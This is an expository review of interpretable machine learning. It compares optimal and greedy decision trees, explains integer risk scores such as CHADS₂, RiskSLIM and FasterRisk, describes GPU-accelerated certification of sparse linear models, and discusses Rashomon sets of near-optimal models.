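Column generation was faster than STreeD in 76 of the 77 settings that both certified, with a geometric mean speedup of about 22 times. The speedup was 38 times at depths 2 and 3, and 10 times at depths 4 and 5.

Hardware probably explains part of this advantage. At depths 4 and 5, column generation used a GPU in 40 of its 44 runs. In a separate experiment, Tu and Fan ran a closely related version of their method, with the same subtree calculations, on eight CPU threads. It certified 29 of the 44 settings, fewer than the 33 that STreeD certified in the main comparison. The formulation may still be an advance because it suits parallel computing, but these results don't show that it would beat STreeD at those depths without a GPU.

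### What exact methods still can't do

The three settings that column generation failed to certify were all at depth 5. Two used a dataset of about 100,000 hospital records with 315 yes-or-no features. The third used a dataset of 786,363 transactions and had no penalty on splits.

The number of features is often a bigger obstacle than the number of rows. Tu and Fan used five of the same datasets in their work on feature reduction, but divided each numerical feature into up to 100 intervals instead of about ten:

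| Dataset | Rows | Yes-or-no features, about 10 intervals | Yes-or-no features, up to 100 intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,381 | 71 | 230 |
| Diabetes hospital records | 101,766 | 315 | 544 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 57 | 375 |
| FICO credit data | 10,459 | 159 | 758 |
| Transactions | 786,363 | 131 | 653 |

With about ten intervals, STreeD certified nearly every depth-4 tree within ten minutes. With the finer intervals, on the same model of processor, the typical depth-4 run used the full ten minutes, and STreeD returned no tree at depths 5 to 7. Finer intervals take longer because they create many more possible groups. For the FICO data at depth 4, the formula gives at most about 415 million groups with 159 features and 219 billion with 758. The actual numbers are lower because thresholds for the same feature overlap, but the increase is still very large.

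Searching over the original numeric values can still take too long. Van der Linden and colleagues gave ConTree 24 hours per dataset at depths of up to 4, and it failed to finish on 17 of the 109 datasets. They consider STreeD practical at depth 4 for up to about 250 yes-or-no features with 100,000 rows, or 150 features with a million rows.

One way around the limit is to search only some of the features. Tu and Fan's Adaptive STreeD starts with the 20 features that a random forest ranks highest and finds the best tree that uses only those. It then keeps the features in that tree, replaces the others and searches again. At depths 2 to 4, its training accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of full STreeD's in 60 of 75 comparisons. However, it can certify a tree as optimal only among trees that use the currently selected features.

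For people who want a readable tree, these limits matter less than they might seem. Van der Linden and colleagues tried several ways of converting numbers into yes-or-no features and found that the choice made no significant difference to their analysis. Very deep trees also may not predict better. Adaptive STreeD could build trees of depth 7, but its test accuracy was highest at depth 3 on two datasets, depth 4 on two and depth 5 on one.

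### Why earlier comparisons disagreed

A certificate of optimality applies only to the training data, so an optimal tree may not predict new cases better than a greedy one. Bertsimas and Dunn reported in 2017 that optimal trees were 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate on new data than trees from CART, the standard greedy method. Demirović and colleagues found the same with MurTree. But Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2021) and Marton and colleagues (2024) got worse results from optimal methods, and Zharmagambetov and colleagues questioned whether such trees should be called optimal.

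Van der Linden and colleagues, a group at Delft University of Technology, reviewed these experiments and found that the main difference was the depth limit:

| Comparison | Optimal trees | Greedy or other trees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertsimas and Dunn | Depth up to 4 | Same depth | Optimal trees better by 1 to 2 points |
| Bertsimas and Dunn | Depth 4 | Depth up to 10 | Greedy trees very slightly better |
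| Demirović and colleagues | Depth up to 4 | Depth up to 4 | Optimal trees better by 1 to 2 points |
| Zharmagambetov and colleagues | Depth up to 4, or a high size penalty | Depth up to 30 | Greedy trees often better |
| Marton and colleagues | Depth 4 | Usually up to depth 7 to 10 | Optimal method second to last |

Most researchers who propose optimal methods want the best small tree, so they compare optimal and greedy trees under the same size limit. Researchers who propose other methods usually want the most accurate tree of any size. Both groups' results can be true, because a large greedy tree can make up for poor early splits with more splits later.

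The other difference was tuning, the choice of a size limit or penalty that suits each dataset. Zharmagambetov and colleagues set GOSDT's penalty so high that its trees averaged no more than 3.4 leaves on any dataset. Marton and colleagues tuned the other methods but fixed the optimal method's depth at 4. Sullivan and colleagues (2024), who proposed a Bayesian method called MAPTree, averaged the results of each setting over all datasets instead of choosing the best setting for each dataset. They also limited the depth of every method except their own.

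Supporters of optimal trees have made similar mistakes. The researchers who introduced GOSDT sometimes set λ to 1/L to get trees with at most L leaves. At L = 10, λ is 0.1, so a tree with ten leaves and no mistakes has an objective of 1.0. With two labels, a single leaf is wrong at most half the time, so its objective is at most 0.6. The setting therefore rules out many trees with ten or fewer leaves, as well as all larger ones.

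### Results on 109 datasets

The Delft group then ran the largest comparison so far, building optimal trees with STreeD and greedy trees with CART on 109 real datasets with two labels and between 250 and 100,000 rows. They divided numerical features into about ten intervals for both methods and used cross-validation to tune tree size.

At the same depth limit, the optimal trees were more accurate on new data by an average of 1.3 percentage points at depth 3, 1.6 at depth 4 and 1.7 at depth 5. All three differences were statistically significant. They amount to about 13 to 17 fewer mistakes per 1,000 predictions.

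Without a depth limit, CART was marginally more accurate than optimal trees of depth 5, but its trees were five times as large. The main benefit of optimal search is therefore a smaller tree of about the same accuracy, or better accuracy at a given size.

Because any single depth limit is arbitrary, the group also compared the methods across tree sizes. For each limit from 1 to 16 leaves, they recorded the test error of the best tree up to that size, then averaged the errors. STreeD did significantly better than CART on this measure whenever it minimized mistakes directly. Its advantage was largest at small sizes and shrank as extra leaves stopped helping both methods.

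Tuning a limit on depth, a limit on the number of questions or a penalty on leaves gave similar accuracy, and each was more accurate than no tuning. Tuning only the depth was fastest but produced larger trees.

Optimal search can also minimize the number of mistakes directly. Greedy methods can't simply choose the question that removes the most mistakes, because a useful first question may remove none. Suppose 30 of 100 patients are ill, and a question divides them into two groups of 50, one with 6 ill patients and the other with 24. The best prediction in both groups is still "healthy", so there are 30 mistakes before and after the split. CART instead uses Gini impurity, which measures how mixed the labels are. In this example it falls from 42 to about 35.5, so the split counts as an improvement.

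An optimal method doesn't need a substitute measure such as Gini impurity or entropy, since it chooses the first question based on the finished tree. When the Delft group made STreeD minimize either measure, its trees were significantly less accurate on new data than when it minimized mistakes. CART's trees were more accurate when it used these measures than when it minimized mistakes.

### More data and more noise

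Costa and Pedreira suggested in 2023 that greedy and optimal trees become more alike as the amount of data grows. This is plausible because a greedy method with more data is less likely to choose a question by chance. But more data can't help if the question that looks best at first isn't part of an optimal tree.

To test this, the Delft group generated data from random trees of depth 3 with up to eight leaves. With more than 1,000 rows, both methods predicted new cases perfectly, but CART used 11 leaves on average and the optimal trees only eight. When the researchers limited CART to depth 4, one level deeper than the true trees, its accuracy levelled off at about 98% even as they added more data.

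The results on large real datasets were similar. With 10,000 training rows from a dataset about electricity prices, CART and a depth-3 optimal tree were about equally accurate, but the optimal tree had eight leaves and CART's had over 100. With still more data, CART without a depth limit kept gaining accuracy by growing trees too large for anyone to read, with tens of thousands of nodes on some datasets. More data therefore did not make the two methods' trees more alike.

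An older objection is that optimal trees overfit, meaning they learn chance patterns in the training data. Dietterich argued in 1995 that the more models an algorithm searches, the more likely it is to find one that fits by luck. The Delft group confirmed this for small datasets, where optimal trees of untuned size did worse on new cases than greedy trees of the same depth. Tuning the size removed the problem, and the tuned optimal trees remained more accurate than CART's at every noise level when the group changed some of the labels in its artificial data.

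An analyst can search every tree of a given size and still use held-out cases to decide what size to allow, which answers Dietterich's objection in general. The objection is still a good reason not to run an optimal method at a fixed depth on a few hundred patients.

### How much the doubts still matter

The Delft study explains most of the conflicting results, but some of its choices favor optimal trees. The group developed STreeD and has an interest in its success. They also left out datasets with more than 50 features or more than eight numerical ones to keep the searches manageable. The results may not carry over to datasets where exact search is slow, and an interrupted search on those datasets can do worse than a greedy method.

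The advantage was also less certain in some of the group's additional tests. When both methods used the original numeric values on the 92 datasets that ConTree could finish, optimal trees were better by 1.2 points at depth 3 and 1.4 at depth 4, but neither difference was statistically significant. The group also tested balanced accuracy, which gives every label equal weight, however rare. On this measure, optimal trees were 0.9 points better on average at depth 5, but CART had the better average rank, so the optimal trees' lead came from a few large wins.

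Exact search has alternatives besides the greedy method CART. Zharmagambetov and colleagues got their best results from TAO, which starts with a complete tree and repeatedly improves parts of it. The Delft group leaves a comparison with such methods to future work. If TAO or SPLIT usually finds trees nearly as good as optimal ones, many users will have little reason to wait for an exact search.

An accuracy improvement of 1.5 percentage points can be hard to notice in a single project. On a test set of 200 patients, it means three more correct predictions, and a different random choice of test patients could easily reverse it. Someone who cares only about accuracy would usually do better with a random forest than with any single tree.

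The case for optimal trees is strongest when people have to read the model, but it assumes that smaller trees are easier to understand. The evidence for that assumption comes from trees with at most 11 leaves. It gives only weak support for choosing an optimal tree with eight leaves over a greedy one with 11, because the difference in size is so small. The choice between eight leaves and more than 100 is much clearer, even without a study of trees that large.

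With a certificate, an analyst also knows that no tree of the same depth fits the training data better using the same yes-or-no features. Test accuracy doesn't measure this benefit. On the 11 datasets in Tu and Fan's junction-tree experiment, CART's depth-3 trees misclassified an average of 23.5% of the training cases, and the best possible trees misclassified 21.9%. If 21.9% is still too high, the analyst has to try better features, a deeper tree or another kind of model.

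## Optimal scoring systems and sparse linear models

As with trees, the question for scoring systems is whether a provably optimal model improves enough on one found by a quick method to justify the extra computing time. The answer matters because scoring systems are so common. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) calls risk scores arguably the most popular predictive models for high-stakes decisions over the past century. A risk score is a scoring system that converts its total into a probability, whereas the sleep apnea screen gives only a yes or no.

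*Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2019) reproduces CHADS₂, a well-known scoring system that estimates stroke risk in patients with an irregular heartbeat. A panel of experts chose its risk factors and points.

| Risk factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | 1 |
| Hypertension | 1 |
| Age 75 or over | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 |
| Previous stroke or transient ischemic attack | 2 |

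| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of stroke | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 5.9% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 18.2% |

An 80-year-old with hypertension scores 2, which means a risk of 4.0%. A previous stroke would raise the score to 4 and the risk to 8.5%.

Algorithms that learn risk scores from data usually convert the total with the logistic function,

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)),

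where s is the total plus a fixed constant. The risk is 50% at s = 0 and 12% at s = −2. Each extra point multiplies the odds (the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by e, or about 2.7. In CHADS₂ a point multiplies the odds by only about 1.5, which corresponds to adding 0.4 to s.

### Why rounding goes wrong

The traditional way to set a scoring system's points from data is to fit a logistic regression, which allows fractional weights, and round the results to whole numbers. In a made-up example, the regression gives a constant of −2.8, a weight of 2.0 for a previous stroke and 0.4 for each of three minor risk factors. The weights round to 2, 0, 0 and 0 and the constant to −3, so the minor factors no longer affect the score.

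| Patient | Risk before rounding | Risk after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| No risk factors | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| Three minor factors | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| Previous stroke only | 31.0% | 26.9% |
| All four | 59.9% | 26.9% |

Here, multiplying everything by 2.5 solves the problem. The constant becomes −7 and the points become 5, 1, 1 and 1. Dividing the total by 2.5 before applying the logistic function restores the original risks exactly. Real weights rarely scale to whole numbers this neatly, and it is hard to know which multiplier to use.

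Rounding each weight separately also ignores how features overlap. If a model includes two nearly identical measurements of blood pressure, each with a weight of 0.6, their combined weight is 1.2. Rounding both up gives a total of 2, while rounding one up and the other down gives 1, which is much closer.

The weights may also be poor before rounding. The lasso, a popular method for fitting sparse models, penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to zero. A very sparse model needs a heavy penalty, which also shrinks the remaining weights. Liu and colleagues give an example with lasso weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. The penalty has already made these worse than the unpenalized weights, and rounding them to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 makes the predictions even worse.

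### The optimization problem

The alternative is to search directly for the best whole-number weights. The problem in *FasterRisk* is to

minimize Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · xᵢ + w₀))),

with at most k nonzero weights in w, each weight a whole number from −5 to 5, and a whole-number constant w₀. Here xᵢ holds the features of patient i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't. The sum is the logistic loss. A patient adds 0.11 to it if the model gave the actual outcome a probability of 90%, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 2.30 if it gave 10%. Confident mistakes therefore cost the most.

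Without the two constraints on the weights, this problem would be easy, because the loss is convex and an algorithm can find the minimum by repeatedly taking steps that reduce it. Either constraint alone makes the problem NP-hard.

Limiting the number of features splits the problem into a separate bowl for each choice of features, and correlated features make it hard to tell which bowl is deepest, as in sparse linear regression. The whole-number constraint adds difficulty even after the features are fixed. Five nonzero weights between −5 and 5 allow 100,000 combinations for each value of the constant. The bottom of the bowl usually lies between these combinations, and the nearest one isn't always the best, as the blood pressure example shows.

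### SLIM and RiskSLIM

The Supersparse Linear Integer Model (SLIM), introduced in 2013, searches for the whole-number weights that make the fewest mistakes at a single yes-or-no threshold. Its scores work well at that threshold, but they don't provide probabilities and may rank patients poorly at other thresholds.

Ustun and Rudin designed RiskSLIM to provide probabilities. It minimizes the average logistic loss plus a penalty C₀ for each feature used. Users can add rules, such as allowing at most three age thresholds or requiring any score that uses sex to also use hypertension.

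RiskSLIM searches with a general-purpose solver for problems with integer variables. Such solvers work best with linear functions, so RiskSLIM approximates the curved loss from below with planes that touch it at chosen points. The minimum of this approximation is a lower bound on the true minimum, and the best scoring system found so far gives an upper bound. The optimality gap is the difference between the two bounds divided by the upper bound. Each new plane improves the approximation, and a gap of zero proves that the scoring system is optimal.

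An earlier version of the method solved each approximate problem to proven optimality before adding another cutting plane. On a difficult artificial dataset with 50,000 rows and 20 features, it stalled in round 86 and still had a poor scoring system after six hours. RiskSLIM instead adds planes during a single branch-and-bound search. On the same data, it came within 10% of the optimum in 9 minutes and found the optimal scoring system after 234 minutes, then spent the remaining time narrowing the optimality gap. Proving that a scoring system is optimal can take longer than finding it. Ustun and Rudin report that RiskSLIM did both within minutes on many real datasets.

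As with trees, the proof also helps when a certified score fits badly, because the hospital then knows that rounding isn't the cause and that it has to relax one of its requirements or collect better data.

### FasterRisk

By 2022 RiskSLIM was the leading method, but it was slow on data with many correlated features. When Liu and colleagues gave it 15 minutes per run, it timed out on models with more than seven features for a dataset of mushrooms, more than two for COMPAS and more than one for the FICO credit data. Their own method, FasterRisk, gives up the certificate in return for speed. It has three stages:

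1. **A sparse model with fractional weights.** The algorithm starts with no features, tries adding each one and keeps the ten best models. It extends each of these by another feature, again keeps the ten best, and continues until the models have k features. No weight may go outside the range from −5 to 5.
2. **A pool of alternatives.** It swaps one feature in the best model for another and readjusts the weights. A swap qualifies if the loss rises by no more than a set tolerance, usually 30%.
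3. **Scaled rounding.** For each model in the pool, it tries 20 multipliers, the largest of which brings the biggest weight to 5. It rounds one weight at a time, each time choosing the weight and direction that keep an estimate of the added loss lowest. After rounding one blood pressure weight up, it can therefore round the other down.

FasterRisk finished within minutes. It had a higher AUC than RiskSLIM and several rounding methods on the training and test data of all six datasets in the main comparison. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. One of FasterRisk's five-item scores for predicting whether a breast lesion is malignant had an AUC of 0.854 on the training data and 0.853 on the test data. Another score that replaced the item about the lesion's oval shape with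 one for being 45 or older did about equally well.

FasterRisk beat RiskSLIM, which is designed to find the optimum, even though FasterRisk doesn't certify that its scores are optimal. One reason is that RiskSLIM often ran out of time, though FasterRisk still did much better when RiskSLIM had an hour. The other is that RiskSLIM doesn't use multipliers, so its optimum is only the best of a smaller set of scores. With five features and a multiplier of 2.5, FasterRisk can choose from about 2.5⁵, or 98, times as many scores. Even a certified RiskSLIM score could therefore be worse than an uncertified one from the larger set.

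Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how much loss the rounding can add, but they don't prove that the first stage finds the best fractional model. The beam search can miss that model if the best set of five features doesn't contain a good set of four.

### Proving that a sparse model is optimal

Later work fills this gap for fractional weights. Liu, Shafiee and Lodi (2025), in *Scalable First-order Method for Certifying Optimal k-Sparse GLMs*, consider generalized linear models, a family that includes linear regression for numerical outcomes and logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes. They

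minimize loss(β) + λ₂ × Σⱼ βⱼ², with at most k nonzero weights, each between −M and M.

The squared term, a ridge penalty, discourages large weights. In linear regression, choosing the k features that minimize the loss is called best-subset selection.

The algorithm uses branch and bound, and each branch fixes which features may enter the model. Suppose the best model so far has an objective of 100. The algorithm splits the remaining models into those that may use age and those that may not. If it can prove that every model without age has an objective of at least 104, it discards them all at once. If the lower bound for the models that may use age is 97, it splits that group by another feature.

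The lower bounds come from a relaxation, an easier problem in which a feature can be partly in the model. Feature j gets a share zⱼ between 0 and 1, the shares can add up to at most k, and the absolute value of the weight βⱼ can't exceed M × zⱼ. This makes the problem convex again. Every model allowed in the original problem is still allowed, with shares of 0 and 1 and the same objective value, so the relaxation's minimum is never higher than the original problem's minimum.

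A relaxation that is too loose gives bounds too low to discard anything. With k = 2 and M = 2, for example, a relaxed solution could use 20 features with weights of 0.2 and shares of 0.1, because the shares add up to only 2. To discourage this, the relaxation replaces βⱼ² in the ridge penalty with βⱼ²/zⱼ. Each of the 20 features then adds 0.4 × λ₂ instead of 0.04 × λ₂, while the penalty for a feature with a share of 1 stays the same.

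An iterative algorithm approaches the relaxation's minimum from above, so its current value isn't a valid lower bound if it stops early. Liu and colleagues therefore also compute a value from the dual problem, a companion problem whose values never exceed that minimum. In the example, the algorithm can discard the branch once the dual value reaches 100. If the current value falls below 100 first, tightening this bound further can't eliminate the branch, so the algorithm splits it immediately.

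### Moving the search to graphics processors

A graphics processor (GPU) is fast when it can apply the same operation to many numbers at once. The 2025 method suits a GPU because it mostly multiplies a matrix by a vector. Standard solvers for the relaxation don't suit a GPU well because they have to solve large systems of equations, and some specialized solvers don't because they update one weight at a time. On an artificial regression problem with 16,000 rows and 16,000 features, a GPU reduced the 2025 method's time for the first lower bound from 19.5 seconds to 2.1.

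*GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* (Liu, Lodi and Shafiee, 2026) uses a GPU to compute the bounds throughout the search. In a test on customer data from the bank Santander, with 4,459 rows, 4,735 features and a model limited to ten nonzero weights, this cut the time spent on bounds from 3,536 seconds to 909. The total time fell only from 5,808 seconds to 3,135, because the CPU still had to look for good models in each branch.

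In *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, Liu and Lodi (2026) moved that work to the GPU as well and processed hundreds or thousands of branches together. The table compares their program with its predecessor, which handled one branch at a time, under a three-hour limit. Dorothea is a drug-discovery dataset.

| Data | Rows | Features | Nonzero weights allowed | One branch at a time | In batches |
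|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santander | 4,459 | 4,735 | 10 | 3,901 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Dorothea | 2,300 | 89,989 | 5 | 19 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Dorothea | 2,300 | 89,989 | 45 | Unfinished, gap 0.06% | 2,198 seconds |
| Artificial, yes-or-no outcome | 16,000 | 16,000 | 10 | 7,790 seconds | 101 seconds |
| Artificial, yes-or-no outcome | 500 | 500 | 10 | Unfinished, gap 70% | 4,348 seconds |

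The batch version closed the gap on every problem that Liu and Lodi report. It was about 75 times faster on the Santander problem, but slower on the easiest Dorothea problem, where the search had only 11 branches and so little to process in parallel. On the smallest artificial problem, the commercial solvers Gurobi and MOSEK still had gaps of 28% and 7% after three hours. Both solvers ran on eight processor cores without a GPU, so hardware accounts for some of the difference.

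The smallest problem in the table was the hardest. There are about 3 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 10 features out of 16,000 and only 2.5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 10 out of 500, yet the smaller problem needed 3.76 million branches and the larger one 3,865. With 16,000 rows, the relevant features are easy to identify, and the bounds quickly eliminate the rest. With 500 rows, many feature sets fit almost equally well, so the algorithm has to rule them out in much smaller groups. Creating and managing branches on the CPU took 73% of the time in the 500-feature run, so a faster GPU would have made little difference.

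*A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models* (Lucas, Meng and Mazumder, 2026) develops a similar approach for linear regression, but penalizes each feature the model uses instead of limiting their number. With 10,000 rows and 100,000 features, the method took an average of 257 seconds on a GPU and 8,911 on a CPU, while L0BnB, an earlier specialized program, took 1,514. These times are for processing one branch at a time. On another problem with 100,000 features, batches of 100 let the GPU process over 25 times as many branches per second.

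These searches stopped at a gap of 1%, so a slightly better model with different features might still exist. L0BnB was faster on some easy problems, taking 1.4 seconds when only five features mattered, compared with 19 seconds for the GPU program. When the noise had twice the variance of the signal, the GPU program did not reach a 1% gap within four hours.

The run times on artificial data may also be optimistic. The penalties strongly affect the speed, and Lucas and colleagues chose them using their knowledge of the true features, which nobody has with real data. In one set of experiments, the GPU program took 85 seconds with a tenth of the chosen ridge penalty and 10 seconds with ten times as much. With a twentieth of the chosen penalty per feature, it didn't finish.

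### What the certificate covers

A certificate with a gap of zero proves that no model with at most k nonzero weights has a lower training objective, for the chosen values of λ₂ and M. The GPU methods prove this for fractional weights, so they don't certify a score in whole points. But dividing a score's points by its multiplier gives a model with fractional weights, and if those weights stay within M, its objective can't be lower than the certified minimum. A hospital could therefore build a score with FasterRisk and calculate its objective with the same ridge penalty. If the result is within 1% of the certified minimum, searching longer for better points can lower the objective very little.

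As with trees, the proof of optimality doesn't extend to new patients. Suppose a researcher records 100 random variables for each of 50 patients and looks for the one that best predicts blood pressure. By chance alone, the best variable will typically have a correlation of nearly 0.4 with blood pressure and appear to explain about 15% of its variation. An exact search will find this variable and correctly prove that it fits best, but the variable won't help predict blood pressure in new patients.

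Best-subset selection overfits noisy data because it picks the features that fit best, partly by luck, and without a ridge penalty gives them their full weights. Lucas and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a ridge penalty reduces this overfitting. The lasso's shrinkage can also help with noisy data, although it does great harm to very short models when the signal is strong. Cross-validation can help choose k and λ₂, and Liu and colleagues used it to set the ridge penalty for Santander and Dorothea. Overfitting is less of a danger for a short score trained on plenty of data, such as the one for breast lesions, whose AUC was almost the same on training and test patients.

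The features in an optimal model also may not be the ones that affect the outcome. Liu and Lodi generated data with 1,000 features in which only every hundredth one affected the outcome and neighboring features had a correlation of 0.9. They collected the 1,000 best models with up to ten features. Nearly all the features that appeared most often did affect the outcome, but feature 599 appeared in place of feature 600 because the two carry almost the same information. In a hospital, two such features might be closely related blood tests. If a certified model uses only one of them, that is no evidence that the other is medically irrelevant.

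## When many models are equally good

Even when a model is proven optimal, thousands of others may fit the training data almost as well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. D'Amour (2021) points out in *Revisiting Rashomon* that such models can reach the same accuracy by processing the data in substantially different ways.

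The Rashomon set contains every model that is nearly as good as the best one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as

{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ },

where F is a class of models, L is the loss on the training data, f* is the model in F with the lowest loss, and θ is a tolerance that the user chooses. For decision trees, Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, use the objective with a penalty of λ per leaf and express the tolerance as a proportion. A tree belongs to the set if its objective is at most (1 + ε) times the lowest. If the best tree for 1,000 patients has an objective of 0.30, a tolerance of 3% admits trees up to 0.309. A tree with the same number of leaves may therefore make nine more mistakes.

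### Two trees that disagree

Suppose a hospital has these invented records of 100 patients:

| Over 60 | Hypertension | Patients | Had a stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 30 | 27 |
| Yes | No | 20 | 10 |
| No | Yes | 20 | 10 |
| No | No | 30 | 3 |

One tree predicts a stroke for everyone over 60, and another predicts a stroke for everyone with hypertension, regardless of age. Each makes 26 mistakes with two leaves, so at λ = 0.02 both have an objective of 0.30. Using both features in one tree doesn't reduce the mistakes, because half the patients with exactly one risk factor had a stroke and any tree gets 20 of those 40 wrong. Both trees are therefore optimal.

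The two trees disagree about all 40 of those patients. For a 70-year-old with normal blood pressure, one tree predicts a stroke and the other does not, and the data give no reason to prefer either prediction.

Equally accurate models can disagree more often when they make more mistakes. Two models with yes-or-no predictions disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong. If each misclassifies 2% of patients, they can disagree on at most 4%, but if each misclassifies 26%, they can disagree on up to 52%.

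### Does a large set contain a simple model?

Semenova, Rudin and Parr argue that a large Rashomon set makes it likely that a simple, accurate model exists, even before anyone has found it. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A complex class of models contains a simpler class. For example, linear models include scoring systems.
2. The complex class has a large Rashomon set.
3. The simple models are spread throughout the complex class, so every model in the Rashomon set has a simple one close to it.
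4. The loss is smooth, meaning that models close to each other have similar losses.
5. Therefore some simple models are in the Rashomon set too, and a larger set has room for more of them.
6. Simple classes are less prone to overfitting, so these models should also do well on new cases.

The size of the set of good models matters because the nearest simple model has to fall inside it. If only a tiny region of the complex class is good, rounding a model's weights can easily move the model outside that region.

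The logistic loss used to fit risk scores is smooth. If rounding changes every patient's score by at most 0.1, the average loss changes by at most 0.1. The number of mistakes isn't smooth, because moving a predicted risk from 49% to 51% can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, so the theorem doesn't directly cover trees that minimize mistakes.

It is also unclear how large the Rashomon set has to be. As an illustration, Semenova and colleagues treat the simple class as a random sample of the complex one. If 1% of the complex models are good, a sample of 459 has a 99% chance of including at least one good model. But Heile and colleagues cite later measurements by Semenova's group in which even large Rashomon sets made up only about 10⁻³⁷ percent of all models in the class. At that proportion, the sample would need about 5 × 10³⁹ models for the same chance.

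The argument therefore works only if simple models lie much closer to the accurate models than random ones do. This is plausible for trees, because the first few questions in a deep tree often account for most of its accuracy, but the theorem assumes it. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling is artificial and that most of their conditions are hard to verify.

They suggest running several standard algorithms on the data as an easier check. If all are about equally accurate, the Rashomon set may be large, and it is worth searching for a simple model. For example, eight other algorithms did about as well on the Broward County data as the short CORELS rule lists. Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee that the search for a simple model will succeed.

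### Why noisy data favor simple models

Courts, hospitals and lenders try to predict events that depend partly on chance, such as whether someone will find a job after leaving prison. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that this randomness, or noise, is why simple models often do well on such data.

Noise makes good models harder to tell apart. With 1,000 test cases, a model's measured error rate typically differs from its true rate by about 0.7 percentage points if the true rate is 5%, and by 1.4 points if it is 30%. Complex models also overfit more on noisy data, so an analyst who uses cross-validation will choose a simpler class of models.

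The researchers tested this by randomly changing labels in four datasets. As they added noise, the gap between training and held-out accuracy grew for CART trees of a fixed depth, and cross-validation selected shallower trees. They also found that simpler model classes had a larger share of their models in the Rashomon set. This held for trees of depths 1 to 7 on 14 datasets and for linear models with one to four features on six datasets.

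A model belongs to the Rashomon set if it performs nearly as well as the best model in its own class, so most one-question trees could qualify simply because the best one-question tree is poor. The share of good models in a simple class is therefore informative only once cross-validation has shown that the class is accurate enough.

In another experiment, the researchers changed up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and listed the near-optimal trees of depth 4. On average, more noise produced more of these trees. For most datasets, it also increased the average disagreement between different sets of predictions. Even without added noise, COMPAS and the FICO credit data had more of these trees than cleaner datasets. The researchers acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mainly on experiments like these. They have proved an upper limit on disagreement that rises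 with noise, but they have not proved a lower limit.

### Is there a trade-off with accuracy?

Semenova and colleagues conclude that people who use black boxes for high-stakes decisions wrongly assume these models are likely to be more accurate. This goes further than their experiments support, since most of them compare simple trees with deeper trees and small linear models with larger ones. They explain why a simple model could match a black box on noisy data, but they don't measure how often one does.

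The more direct evidence varies with the kind of data. The choice of algorithm hardly mattered for the Broward County and New York electrical grid datasets, which were both tables of meaningful features about events that are hard to predict. But on some large datasets, CART's most accurate trees were unreadable. Although *The Standard Interpretable Model* attributes the trade-off to model design, its concepts-only language model predicted far worse than an ordinary one.

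A trade-off is therefore most likely where noise is low and the pattern is complicated, as in recognizing photographs or predicting text. Even with tabular data, a large Rashomon set only shows that many models are about as good as the best in the class searched, so a model from another class could be better than all of them.

### Choosing among good models

Rashomon sets offer a way to select interpretable models without a definition of interpretability. Xin and colleagues propose that an algorithm find all the models that are good enough and let the user choose. A cardiologist can then reject a tree whose first question makes no medical sense, without writing a rule against it in advance. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) presents this flexibility as one of the main benefits of the Rashomon effect.

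It also works for criteria that people can formalize but find hard to optimize directly. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, listed the 10 million best trees for a dataset and then measured each tree's fairness as the difference between two groups in the share of actual positive cases it identified. They could then pick the trees with the best combinations of accuracy and fairness.

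The optimal model matters less once models that perform almost as well are available. If the best tree misclassifies 260 of 1,000 patients in the training data and another misclassifies 262, a slightly different sample could easily reverse their order. Exact search is still useful because it shows how good a model of that class can be, but it doesn't establish that the optimal model is the right one.

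The third problem, measuring explanations, gets harder. In the hospital example, age is all that matters in the age tree and doesn't matter at all in the other tree. Accurate explanations of these equally good models would disagree, and a doctor couldn't learn from either how important age is for strokes. Xin and colleagues therefore report a range for each feature, from its lowest importance in any good model to its highest.

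Arslan and colleagues tested how many trees one needs to get a stable answer. They removed one feature at a time and measured how much worse the best remaining trees became. In the hospital example, removing age doesn't change the best objective, because the hypertension tree is still available, but the second-best objective rises from 0.30 to 0.52. Someone who looked only at the best tree would therefore conclude that age is useless.

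An experiment on 29 real datasets compared feature importance rankings from the single best tree and from the best 100 trees with those from the best 10,000. For the top five features, the Jaccard index (the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one) was at least 0.8 on 19 datasets with one tree and on 26 with 100. Full rankings were less stable, reaching a rank correlation of 0.7 on only five datasets with one tree and 17 with 100. A hundred trees are often enough to find the most important features, but they are less reliable for ranking all the features.

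### Listing every good tree

TreeFARMS, a program by Xin and colleagues, was the first to list the complete Rashomon set for sparse decision trees. It first finds the lowest objective, then searches again with a more lenient rule for discarding candidates. If the best objective is 0.30 and the tolerance is 3%, TreeFARMS keeps a partly built tree with a lower bound of 0.305, which a search for the single best tree would discard.

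TreeFARMS saves memory by storing subtrees instead of whole trees. If there are 1,000 good subtrees on each side of the first question, they can combine into as many as a million trees, but TreeFARMS needs to store only the 2,000 subtrees. It also groups subtrees that have the same objective value.

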